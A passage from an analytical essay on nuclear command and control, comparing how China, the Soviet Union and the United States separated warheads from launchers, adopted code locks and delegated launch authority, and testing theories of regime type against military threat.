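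A few months later, in January 1967, Mao's nephew, Mao Yuanxin, led a radical group from a military institute in Harbin that tried to occupy nuclear facilities by force, and Nie had them intercepted. In February Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to take over the Lop Nur test base if Mao did not restrain the Red Guards, the young radicals Mao had encouraged. (Tertrais, in the same volume, dates the threat to around December 1966 and calls it indirect.) Each side in the political struggle had therefore tried or threatened to seize part of the nuclear program.

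The worst violence happened in Qinghai. Red Guards, including a faction from the weapons factory, had occupied the provincial newspaper's building in Xining. On February 23 the deputy commander of the military district, Zhao Yongfu, retook it by force. His troops killed 169 civilians and injured 178. On March 5 Premier Zhou Enlai authorized martial law in the province and sent the army to take control of the factory. He assigned enforcement to a committee under Jia Qianrui, the general who had surveyed the warhead storage sites in 1958. By June 17 the program was calm enough to test China's first hydrogen bomb.

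Stokes does not report that any faction obtained a warhead or tried to. The killings took place at a newspaper office, and the Harbin group was trying to seize facilities. But by the spring of 1967, Mao had seen his nephew's followers and a regional commander both try to take control of parts of the nuclear program within weeks, and there had been a massacre in the province where China stored its bombs. These events probably made an impression on him.

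Shortly after the killings, the leadership ordered preparations to move warhead production and storage to safer areas in the interior, and by 1969 Jia and a colleague had begun moving the central store to Taibai. Stokes offers several possible reasons for the move and says there is not enough information to determine which ones mattered. The timing suggests that fear of factions drove the decision, though surveyors had already listed Taibai as a candidate for reserve storage in 1958, and the railway that made the area practical for storage had opened in 1961. The Soviet Union was also becoming more dangerous. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in 1969, Moscow issued nuclear threats that August, and Taibai was much farther from Soviet territory than Qinghai was. The growing stockpile may also have needed more room.

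The next scare came in October 1969, when Defense Minister Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, ordered the armed forces onto higher alert without Mao's clearance, ostensibly against a Soviet attack. Stokes writes that people saw the order as tantamount to a coup and that it infuriated Mao. Cunningham calls this the only known alert of China's nuclear missile force, but notes that little reliable information exists about Lin's intentions or what the nuclear units did. She also cites the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, who points out that China's missiles at the time could not have reached a Soviet city.

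The missile units that Lin alerted did not control warheads in peacetime. 22 Base held the warheads under a different chain of command. If Mao did fear that Lin would use nuclear weapons as leverage, separate custody was protecting him then, whatever the reason for introducing it. Lin died in a plane crash in Mongolia in September 1971, after falling out with Mao.

The Central Military Commission put 22 Base under the Second Artillery only in 1979, three years after Mao's death and the end of the turmoil. This date gives some support to the argument from fear, since leaders relaxed the arrangement after the danger from factions had passed. Even then, the people who stored warheads remained separate from the people who launched missiles. But both groups now had the same commander, much as the main Soviet custodian of warheads spent fifteen years inside the rocket forces. Rulers who worried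 mainly about the head of the missile force would hardly have put him in charge of both.

### What separation was for

The Soviet threat explains the deep tunnels at Taibai better than it explains why China put so much of its stockpile there. A government that mainly feared a surprise strike would have scattered its warheads, and Stokes notes that centralized storage can leave a force open to a disarming first attack. China dealt with this risk by keeping its opponents uncertain about where the smaller stores and launch sites were and how many warheads they held.

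Doctrine made that gamble easier to accept. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and its planners intended to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Under that plan, a missile that takes ten hours to prepare is nearly as useful as one that takes ten minutes, so long as the warheads, missiles and roads survive. In the model of a lock on a nuclear weapon, *f* is therefore small, because separation adds little to the chance that retaliation fails. Kristensen and colleagues add that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would give crews time to join warheads to missiles. Any government with this doctrine can keep the two apart with little risk to its ability to retaliate, whether or not it trusts its officers.

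Strict control still had drawbacks, and Cunningham's account of how Chinese leaders weighed them is the most useful evidence here. Drawing on Chinese military textbooks and histories, she concludes that leaders chose strict control when it conflicted with the survival of the missile force. She finds no evidence that they ever gave commanders advance authority to fire if an enemy killed the leadership. The rules that put the missile force directly under the Central Military Commission date from 1967, the year of the attempted seizures.

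Cunningham's evidence also suggests that China had reasons for separating warheads beyond a lack of better safeguards. Until the 1990s, China relied mainly on physical separation to prevent unauthorized launches. In that decade, Chinese weapons scientists asked the United States for help with technical controls on use. The United States did not provide coded locks, and China probably developed its own or got help from Russia. Cunningham argues that such locks would have made separation redundant, yet China kept it. This is good evidence, but it depends on the inference that China has the locks. If they are poor or cover only some of the weapons, keeping warheads in a mountain would still be a sensible precaution.

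The small size of China's arsenal also made separate storage easier, because a few dozen or a few hundred warheads fit into one well-guarded complex. Stokes suggests that a highly centralized system could also lead leaders to prefer a smaller arsenal. The US Defense Department put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020. It has roughly tripled since then, but there is no confirmation that China has stopped storing warheads separately.

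None of this evidence separates fear of a coup from other motives. Leaders may want strict control because they fear mutinous officers, or because they fear that a frightened local commander will turn a border clash into a nuclear war. Cunningham notes that Chinese leaders have also kept strict control over non-nuclear strategic weapons, which looks more like a general habit of party rule than a response to something specific to warheads. The Cultural Revolution probably strengthened that habit. Strict control used to reduce China's readiness only a little, but that has begun to change.

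### Silos, submarines and early warning

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues that since the 1960s Chinese leaders have designed their nuclear force around whichever country they saw as their main opponent. This applies the military-threat explanation to the number and type of weapons. It may not explain who holds the warheads, but the new weapons give Chinese leaders a stronger reason than before to join warheads to missiles in peacetime.

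Since March 2020 China has been building three fields in its northern deserts with 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. The silos are clearly visible in satellite images, but it is less certain whether they contain missiles. In its annual report on the Chinese military, published on December 23, 2025, the Pentagon assessed that China had "likely loaded" more than 100 of the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists has monitored the fields with commercial satellite images and not found enough evidence to confirm this, though the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted communications.

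Crews can load a missile into a silo and keep its warhead elsewhere. Kristensen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the silo missiles would carry warheads in peacetime. From the forces they can see, they can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. That count covers the warheads China has produced and the missiles they are meant for, but doesn't show where the warheads are. Two of the three silo fields have underground installations that could serve as warhead stores. If China stores warheads there, it would have to move them only a few miles to the missiles instead of hundreds, and could still truthfully describe them as separate.

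The problem is more acute with submarines. China has six ballistic-missile submarines, and in 2022 the Pentagon reported that they had begun "near-continuous" patrols in 2021. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines on patrol carry nuclear warheads, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. The latest Pentagon report does not mention the submarines, which Korda attributes to a new format that leaves out older assessments. The patrols have gaps. On March 8, 2026, satellite images showed four of the six submarines in port on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard.

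The land-based system is hard to copy at sea. If an enemy cuts a missile brigade's communications on land, an officer can carry orders to it in person, as Chinese textbooks provide, but nobody can do that for a submerged submarine. Cunningham writes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider giving submarine crews advance authority to fire, which would reverse half a century of practice. Even giving the navy warheads in peacetime would be a large change, since the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to give them to any of the armed services.

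The Pentagon also believes that China intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike." This means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. The Pentagon reports that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and send an alert to a command center within three or four minutes. Ground-based radars can probably corroborate the alert. In 2019, Cunningham expected China to need about another decade to build a working space-based system. The Pentagon says China likely had five early-warning satellites in orbit by early 2025.

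An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. No crew could bring a warhead out of the Qinling mountains and fit it to a missile in the Gansu desert in that time, so launch on warning works only with missiles that already carry warheads. China could keep warheads and missiles apart in ordinary times, join them as a crisis developed, and then be ready to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues read the evidence roughly this way. They see little sign that China has abandoned its existing policy, and they argue that silos and satellites could simply help it disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis. During an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander chose to fire on the spot instead of evacuating. The report of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion's missiles were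 nuclear.

There are some signs that speed has begun to compete with safeguards. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites official praise in November 2025 for a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy who had removed security measures that slowed down command and control. One commendation is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which measures he removed. But such praise would be surprising if the force's leaders still put control ahead of everything else. Chinese specialists are also aware of the danger of false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation also mentions a 2021 article in the army's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning.

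### The purges

While the missile force was becoming faster, Xi Jinping's government was removing its leaders. In July 2023 it removed the Rocket Force's commander, its political commissar (the party's representative at the top of the force), and several other senior officers. Their replacements came from the navy and the air force. The defense minister, Li Shangfu, lost his post that October. *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the campaign the country's biggest military purge in half a century. The Pentagon's report, as summarized in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), includes removals of generals and admirals not previously made public.

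The purge then reached the body that controls the warheads. On August 28, 2026, China removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission, the government counterpart of the party body, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The commission once had seven members, and their removal left only Xi and one other active member. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts.

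These removals are established, but Xi's reasons for them are uncertain. The official reason, corruption, is credible. The Pentagon attributes malfunctioning lids on some missile silos to corrupt procurement, and satellite images from spring 2024 showed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, which is consistent with repairs. Associated Press' *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) gives the common view that the campaign aims to ensure the military's loyalty to the party and to Xi. The two motives are compatible, since a general who steals from the missile budget also shows that he puts something else ahead of the leader's orders.

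Kristensen and colleagues, whose main work is counting missiles, think the purges make it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military under normal circumstances. They are applying the argument from fear of insiders to the present. Their judgment is plausible, but it rests on what they expect of Xi rather than on any observation of where the warheads are.

One could argue from the same facts that a ruler who has replaced the officers he distrusts has less need to keep warheads apart from missiles to restrain those who remain. The made-up numbers from the Soviet case illustrate how much a purge's effect on loyalty matters. In that case, a safeguard was worth having if the ruler considered losing power more than 0.55 times as bad as a failed retaliation. Suppose a purge leaves only loyal officers, so the same safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a nuclear-armed coup by 0.0005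 instead of 0.002. The ruler should then keep it only if he considers losing power more than 2.2 times as bad as a failed retaliation. If the purge instead breeds resentment and the safeguard cuts the chance by 0.004, the threshold falls to about 0.28. Nobody outside Beijing knows which case is closer to the truth, and perhaps nobody inside it does either.

The argument that China keeps warheads apart because Xi fears his own officers is hard to test, because its proponents could cite either outcome as support. If warheads stay in the depots, they can say Xi still distrusts his officers, and if warheads go onto missiles, they can say the purge removed the officers he distrusted. The order of events is slight evidence against the argument. Construction of the silo fields began three years before the purge, so the leadership committed to a force capable of much higher readiness without first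 replacing the people who would command it. That fits a government responding to a military threat better than one preoccupied with its own generals. But so far the leadership has committed only to missiles, silos and satellites, which a mutinous officer couldn't use for a nuclear strike without a warhead.

Submarines are a clearer test than silos of whether doctrine explains why China keeps warheads apart from missiles. A doctrine of retaliating after an attack gives China a strong reason to arm its submarines, because a boat at sea may survive a strike that destroys the depot at Taibai but can't return for its warheads afterward. If the boats sail without warheads, the reason must be something other than doctrine. The navy might hesitate to put nuclear weapons on boats noisy enough for an enemy to find and sink, but distrust of crews beyond the commission's reach would also be a strong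 candidate. If American officials are right that the boats already carry warheads, Xi has given nuclear weapons to the officers he can supervise least, during the largest military purge since the 1970s.

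## Why the United States adopted code locks late

The United States is usually described as the country that trusted its officers, which is fair for the later Cold War. Soviet and Chinese leaders kept many warheads away from the people who would fire them, while American crews lived beside complete weapons, some of which had no code lock until the 1990s. The reverse was closer to the truth in the first years after the Second World War, when the American armed forces did not have custody of any atomic bombs.

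### Civilian custody and how it ended

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians, and put it in charge of making and keeping atomic bombs. Congress rejected a competing bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), supporters of civilian control expected scientists to work more willingly with civilians, and they also believed that such weapons belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians* traces assertive control in the United States to this act.

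Soldiers secured the storage sites, but the Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the bombs. The Soviet Union seems to have divided the work similarly around 1960, when the KGB guarded warheads in the defense ministry's custody. On paper, the American arrangement was stricter because the custodians were outside the armed forces.

The armed services soon asked for custody of the atomic bombs. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal put their case to President Truman. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Pentagon, recounts the argument. Forrestal said that divided responsibility invited confusion during an attack, and that the crews needed to know the weapon they would use. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied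 that the bomb was a unique weapon and that his own people could look after it more efficiently. Truman, who had told Forrestal a few days earlier that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb, sided with Lilienthal.

Truman's stated reasons were public policy, the link between custody and research, and the state of the world, but he privately told Forrestal that the coming election had also influenced him. He was angry with the services too. In May he had given each of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a written reprimand, and his budget director, James Webb, thought it would be terrible to give atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services." Nobody in this account worried about a coup, but an elected president still distrusted his officers enough to keep the country's most powerful weapon from them during a confrontation with Moscow. The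 argument from fear of insiders would lead us to expect that behavior from an autocrat.

The design of the early bombs allowed Truman and Eisenhower to yield custody to the military gradually. The nuclear material sat in a capsule that crews inserted before use, so a president could release the rest of the bomb and leave the capsule with the Atomic Energy Commission. By the end of July 1950, a month after the Korean War began, 89 of these incomplete bombs were in Britain. In April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs and assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg of the Air Force. By then the military did so much of the inspection and maintenance that the commission's chairman called its custody an empty concept. In June 1953 Eisenhower allowed capsules to go to Guam and to aircraft carriers.

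The military's share of the weapons then grew quickly. Wainstein and colleagues put it at 9 of 1,161 in 1953, 1,358 of 3,620 in 1956, and 8,337 of 12,305 in 1959. For a time the commission kept custody of the most powerful bombs, those above 600 kilotons, even at overseas bases. In February 1959 Eisenhower ordered it to hand these over too, which left it with only a central reserve.

Speed was the main reason. In 1953 the commission estimated that an order to release its weapons would take twelve minutes to get from the president to a storage site. The deputy defense secretary, Roger Kyes, thought this assumed ideal conditions. The Soviet Union now had bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so every step between the president and the bomber crew raised the chance that retaliation would fail. The Pentagon largely repeated Forrestal's arguments, but the danger of a surprise attack had become real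 since 1948. It did not argue that its officers had become more loyal in that time.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

Custody gave officers the physical ability to use the weapons, and Eisenhower also gave some of them permission in advance. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for the air defense of American territory and signed a broader authorization on May 22, 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) contains the detailed instructions that followed. They covered a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad, if there was no time or means to consult the president. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor.

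The instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. Burr notes that if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun the American army in West Germany with tanks alone, the American commander in Europe would have had authority to use nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower knew that authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons was risky. He tightened the wording of the drafts, and in June 1958 he said that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out." He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he was very confident that they would not abuse them. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) includes a record of the briefing John F. Kennedy received the day before his inauguration, at which a general showed him the book of advance authorizations. The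 National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) confirms that commanders still had such instructions in the early 1960s.

The United States accepted the risk because a first strike might kill everyone entitled to order retaliation. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes secret studies which all found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains a partly declassified order for the head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and later the land-based missiles, to follow if a nuclear attack had occurred and he could not reach the Chiefs. The instructions themselves remain secret.

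The closest Soviet parallel is a draft order that would have given Pliyev advance authority to use nuclear weapons in Cuba. Malinovsky never signed it, so the written record, at least, supports the common view that Washington leaned further toward "always." Both governments were concerned that a commander might come under attack while cut off from the capital.

### The inspection of 1960

By the end of the 1950s the United States was also placing weapons with allied forces. American law prohibited foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons, so an American custodian stayed with each one. This worked well enough while the warheads were in storage. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander, an American general, put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete American weapons on their aircraft and missiles. Some of the aircraft had to be ready within 15 minutes.

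The Pentagon said it still had custody because taking a weapon without permission would require an act of force. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for both houses of Congress, disagreed. Senator Clinton Anderson thought loading a bomb onto an allied aircraft already amounted to sharing possession. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States had control while the aircraft was on the ground but lost it "after the wheels are up."

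In November and December 1960 Holifield took a subcommittee to inspect the bases. He later said that American custody there had been token and that "for all practical purposes" friendly nations had the weapons. One base relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander. In its report, the subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to follow the intent of the law and of keeping Congress uninformed. Its recommendations included a permissive action link, or PAL, on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

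The idea came from Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the transcript of a closed committee session in September 1962, he proposed an electronic device with a master control in American hands, in case someone seized the weapons or there was what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt." American politicians therefore feared that allied officers might take nuclear weapons during a coup in countries whose governments the politicians considered unstable or open to Communist infiltration. The argument from fear of insiders attributes this danger to autocrats, but here a democracy used locks to address it, although the insiders belonged to other countries.

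The weapons laboratories began work at once. They first called the device a "prescribed action link," and officials seem to have changed this to "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to the military. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, suspended further deployments for allied forces while his staff reviewed the whole system. In April 1962 he allowed the deployments to resume and ordered locks for those weapons. The memorandum *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that the White House explained this decision to Holifield and his senior colleagues on May 1.

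### Wiesner's five options

Kennedy then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how widely to install the locks. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains Wiesner's memorandum of May 29 and the resulting order, National Security Action Memorandum 160.

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to an organized group that had seized it. He thought existing measures had at least partly dealt with the risk from a deranged person. Making a seized weapon useless would require a design that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with the lock, and no such design was ready.

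The available equipment was crude. Bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock with a numerical code. Bombs that could not take this lock would have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Custodians would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. No equipment was available yet for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile. Wiesner still considered the equipment good enough to start with and set out five options.

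| Option | Weapons covered | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
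| V | Option IV plus American systems based in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the fifth option. His order covered only weapons for NATO commands, though writers sometimes describe it as putting locks on American nuclear weapons in general. It did not cover the missiles and bombers in the United States that would have carried out most of an attack on the Soviet Union.

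The costs show that Kennedy wanted to restrain American units as well as allied forces. The third option, locks on every weapon for allied forces, would have cost $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million, more than half the total, was for weapons held by American units. If the administration had worried only about Turkish or German pilots, it would have stopped at the third option.

Congress and the Joint Chiefs both thought this went too far. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee in September that locks had a useful purpose "in certain areas." But he expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield largely agreed. His committee had wanted protection against saboteurs and spies, and it saw no need for locks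 on weapons aboard American ships or wholly in American hands. By then it was considering a request for $23.3 million, almost exactly Wiesner's figure.

Wiesner had already suggested a way around Lemnitzer's problem, which was that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian beside the weapon. The custodian could then make the weapon ready as quickly as before. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a weapon could have a lock that did not restrain anyone at the site.

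### How the locks spread

Even in Europe, installing PALs took much longer than planned. In 1974, when fighting over Cyprus brought two NATO members, Greece and Turkey, close to war, the defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL. Installation took about two more years, and as late as 1981 about half the American weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

The Strategic Air Command adopted code locks later. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off any decision about that missile until officials had a feasibility report. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a July 1964 letter about a modified installation of PALs on various weapons, so the question was still open two years after Kennedy's order. Effective controls on both bombers and land-based missiles date from about 1976 and 1977. Some were PALs inside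 the warhead, and others were coded switches that blocked the launch or release of the weapon, which served much the same purpose.

Submarines were the last to get code locks. Until the 1990s, a crew could fire its missiles without a code from outside. The navy relied instead on launch procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. It had a better case for delay than the air force because foreigners had no access to its missiles, an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine, and submerged submarines are the hardest forces to send a code to in wartime.

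### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Princeton scholar, argued that for years the air force had a lock on its Minuteman missiles but made it meaningless. He served in the air force from 1972 to 1974 and, according to the National Park Service, worked underground as a launch officer for ten Minutemen, with backup responsibility for forty more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks in the 1960s.

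He claims that before 1977, crews had to set a panel to 00000000 before turning their launch keys, and that every crew knew the number. The air force later denied, in a written statement to Congress, that eight zeros had ever been the code for unlocking or firing these missiles.

Blair (2015) answered with the air force's own manuals. In one from June 1973, the panel's eight switches are at zero under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has a step for turning an enabling switch but none for entering a code. A manual from March 1978 includes a step in which a crew member dials in an unlock code. Judging by their numbers, the two manuals appear to cover different models of the missile, so comparing them doesn't show when the change happened. Better evidence comes from the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which says the command needed to end each launch center's "independent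 launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the center, and that crews would in future receive the code with the launch order.

Whatever the digits were, Blair is right on the point that matters for control. The lock could not stop a crew that had decided to fire because, according to the command's own history, the crews already had everything they needed to enable the missiles. The air force's denial might still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch sends a "secure code" onward, and that code may have been something other than zeros if the zeros were only a setting on the panel.

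The largest American missile force got a working lock fifteen years after Kennedy's order, because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one officer nap on duty. That conflicted with the two-person rule, and the command needed a technical substitute.

Nuclear states are hard to compare because a state can have locks without using them. An outsider who counted PALs in 1970 would have learned little about who could fire which weapons. The same caution applies to the Soviet enabling codes, and even more to China's, because outsiders know less about how either country handled its codes.

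### Four explanations for the delay

The explanation that best fits the argument about regime type is that American presidents trusted their officers to be loyal. They had no experience of military coups at home, and they locked weapons in roughly the order that distrust would suggest, starting with allied forces and ending with their own submarine crews. Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons because he was sure of them. But Truman did not show this trust, and Kennedy spent most of his lock budget on American units in Europe. Trust also can't explain the timing, since nothing suggests that American officers were more loyal in 1959, when they held two-thirds of the stockpile, than in 1948, when they held none.

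Fear of a surprise attack explains the decisions of the 1950s much better. Custody moved to the military as the Soviet arsenal grew, and advance authority followed. But this fear explains less about the locks. American weapons in West Germany were among the closest to the Soviet army and would have had the least warning, so a government that cared only about speed would have locked them last, yet Kennedy began with Europe. In the earlier model, a lock in West Germany greatly reduced the chance of unauthorized use (a large *d*), because allies shared the bases and an invading army might capture them. On a submarine, a lock greatly raised the chance of a failed retaliation (a large *f*). The risk of surprise attack also doesn't justify leaving every Minuteman crew able to fire. Eisenhower had given advance authority to a handful of senior commanders, and codes at the Strategic Air Command's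 headquarters, with copies at its backup command posts, would have preserved that authority.

Resistance by the services helps explain the delay. The Chiefs objected to locks on American weapons, and the Strategic Air Command left the enabling code with its crews until it had its own reason to remove it. Military need is a poor explanation for this resistance, because in 1977 the command accepted a dependence on outside codes that Lemnitzer had described in 1962 as a way of being disarmed. But the services could only delay a president who insisted. Kennedy insisted on locks in Europe, and they were slowly installed. It is unclear whether he or Johnson ever gave an equally firm order about Minuteman.

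Immature technology is the weakest of the four explanations, at least after 1960. Less than two years after the committee first asked about locks, the laboratories had hardware that Wiesner thought good enough for a crash program, and the whole program for Europe cost $23.4 million. Designers could probably have produced something similar in the 1950s if anyone had wanted it. But changes in weapon design did matter. While bombs had separate nuclear capsules, civilian custody of the capsules served the same purpose as a lock. In the late 1950s the laboratories turned to sealed weapons with the nuclear material built in, which were faster to use but left civilians no separate part to withhold. The United States therefore gave up its old safeguard at about the time it sent weapons to allied airfields, and it did not have a new one for a few years.

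The reasons for the delay changed over time. Fear of attack ended civilian custody, and sealed weapons removed the safeguard that had made locks unnecessary. After 1962, the air force was mostly responsible for the delay in fitting locks to Minuteman, and presidents who trusted their officers had little reason to check.

How late the locks were also depends on the starting point. Kennedy's order came 17 years after the first bomb, but about four years after sealed weapons arrived. It may not have been late compared with the Soviet Union, which sent tactical warheads without locks to Cuba a few months after the order. Chinese scientists asked the United States for help with such devices about three decades later. The two Communist governments were ahead in keeping warheads and launchers apart, though the United States had done something similar until the 1950s. There is no good evidence that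 either government adopted locks before the United States did.

### What Congress contributed

The Joint Committee's record is the strongest point in favor of democracies. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about atomic matters. When the department failed to, the committee could find out for itself, because it had its own scientific advisers and its members could visit bases abroad. It also handled the legislation that authorized the commission's spending. Within about 18 months of the committee's tour, the new president had ordered an added safeguard on thousands of weapons that his predecessor's generals had described as secure.

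The press helped too. Ramey writes in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the morning after a secret hearing on custody on February 2, 1960. Eisenhower discussed the matter publicly before noon, and Senator Anderson put out a statement that afternoon.

The Soviet system also had people who watched the custodians. But General Armenopolov, by his own account, cut off the counterintelligence officer who objected to his orders in Belarus, which no American general could have done to Holifield.

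This kind of oversight depended on what Congress cared about. The committee closely examined foreign airfields because it distrusted foreign governments, but it argued against locks on weapons that only Americans could reach. It also worked almost entirely in secret, so few outsiders could ask why locks were more urgent in Turkey than in Montana. The Minuteman crews kept their codes for another 15 years, and when Congress heard about the all-zero codes, the air force told it that the story was false.

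## The view that military threat matters more than regime type, tested on nine nuclear states

The United States moved most of its nuclear weapons from civilian to military custody during the 1950s. It was a democracy throughout the decade, so regime type can't explain the change, but the growing Soviet threat can. Writers who stress military threat expect other governments, elected or not, to loosen control in the same way when they fear a sudden defeat.

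### Feaver, Arceneaux and Narang

In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (winter 1992–93), Feaver noted that reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. He singled out civil-military relations and time pressure. Leaders can leave usable weapons with officers they expect to obey, but will keep the weapons in their own hands if they fear a coup. But a state with a small arsenal and a nuclear-armed enemy nearby will delegate, because it may have to use its weapons quickly or lose them.

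The two factors can conflict. Pakistan has an army that has repeatedly overthrown governments, which is a reason for tight control, and a much stronger neighbor, which is a reason for loose control. Narang complained in a 2014 book that existing theories did not specify which factor would matter more, or when.

Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, tried to answer him by putting the pressures in order. His theory covers the nuclear states other than the United States and the Soviet Union. The first factor is whether the state has a nearby enemy with clearly superior conventional forces that can cross the terrain between them. The second is whether the regime faces serious threats at home, such as a coup, an armed rebellion or mass protest. If neither condition holds, the outcome depends on how much autonomy the armed forces have.

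| Superior enemy nearby | Domestic threat to the regime | Military autonomy | Predicted control | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not decisive | Delegative | France, 1960–1991 |
| Yes | Yes | Not decisive | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Not decisive | Assertive | South Africa under apartheid |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain, Israel, France since 1991 |
| No | No | Low | Assertive | India, China |

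In this theory, the enemy that matters is one with a stronger army, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. Arceneaux explains in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers* that a state that cannot stop an invasion by ordinary means has to threaten to use nuclear weapons first, and that the threat is more believable if a commander near the border can carry it out. A domestic threat, however, favors central control, which denies rivals access to the weapons, reserves the bomb's prestige for the ruler, and protects the warheads from groups that might attack both them and the ruler. Armed forces want to hold the weapons themselves so that they can plan and train without waiting for civilians. To avoid circular reasoning, Arceneaux measures the military's autonomy by who controls its ordinary business, such as appointing senior commanders and deciding on new weapons.

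Narang also thinks the important question is when a state delegates, and he ties the timing to what the weapons are for. A state that plans to use them to stop an invasion has to delegate early in a crisis. A state that hopes to frighten an outside power into helping, as Israel did in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s, can wait until the war is going badly. A state that plans only to retaliate after a nuclear attack, like China, can wait almost to the end. The United States in the Cold War and Britain's submarine force delegated even in peacetime, which Narang attributes to confidence in their procedures and crews. A state might also delegate in peacetime because it fears its communications would not survive the first attack. He thinks Pakistan may briefly have been in that position after its 1998 tests, when it fought India at Kargil in Kashmir.

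The earlier model of a lock shows how the same government can be strict in peacetime and lax in a crisis. With a 1% yearly chance of attack, the lock is worth having if an unauthorized use would do more than 0.44 times as much harm as a failed retaliation. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 50%, that threshold would rise to about 22, and most governments would remove the lock. But frightened officers who have just received live weapons are more likely to fire them without orders. If the crisis made the lock ten times as effective at preventing unauthorized use (a *d* of 0.009), the threshold would fall back to about 2.2. Narang's main worry about Pakistan and North Korea is that they would remove their controls when the controls were most useful.

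### Domestic threat and autocracy

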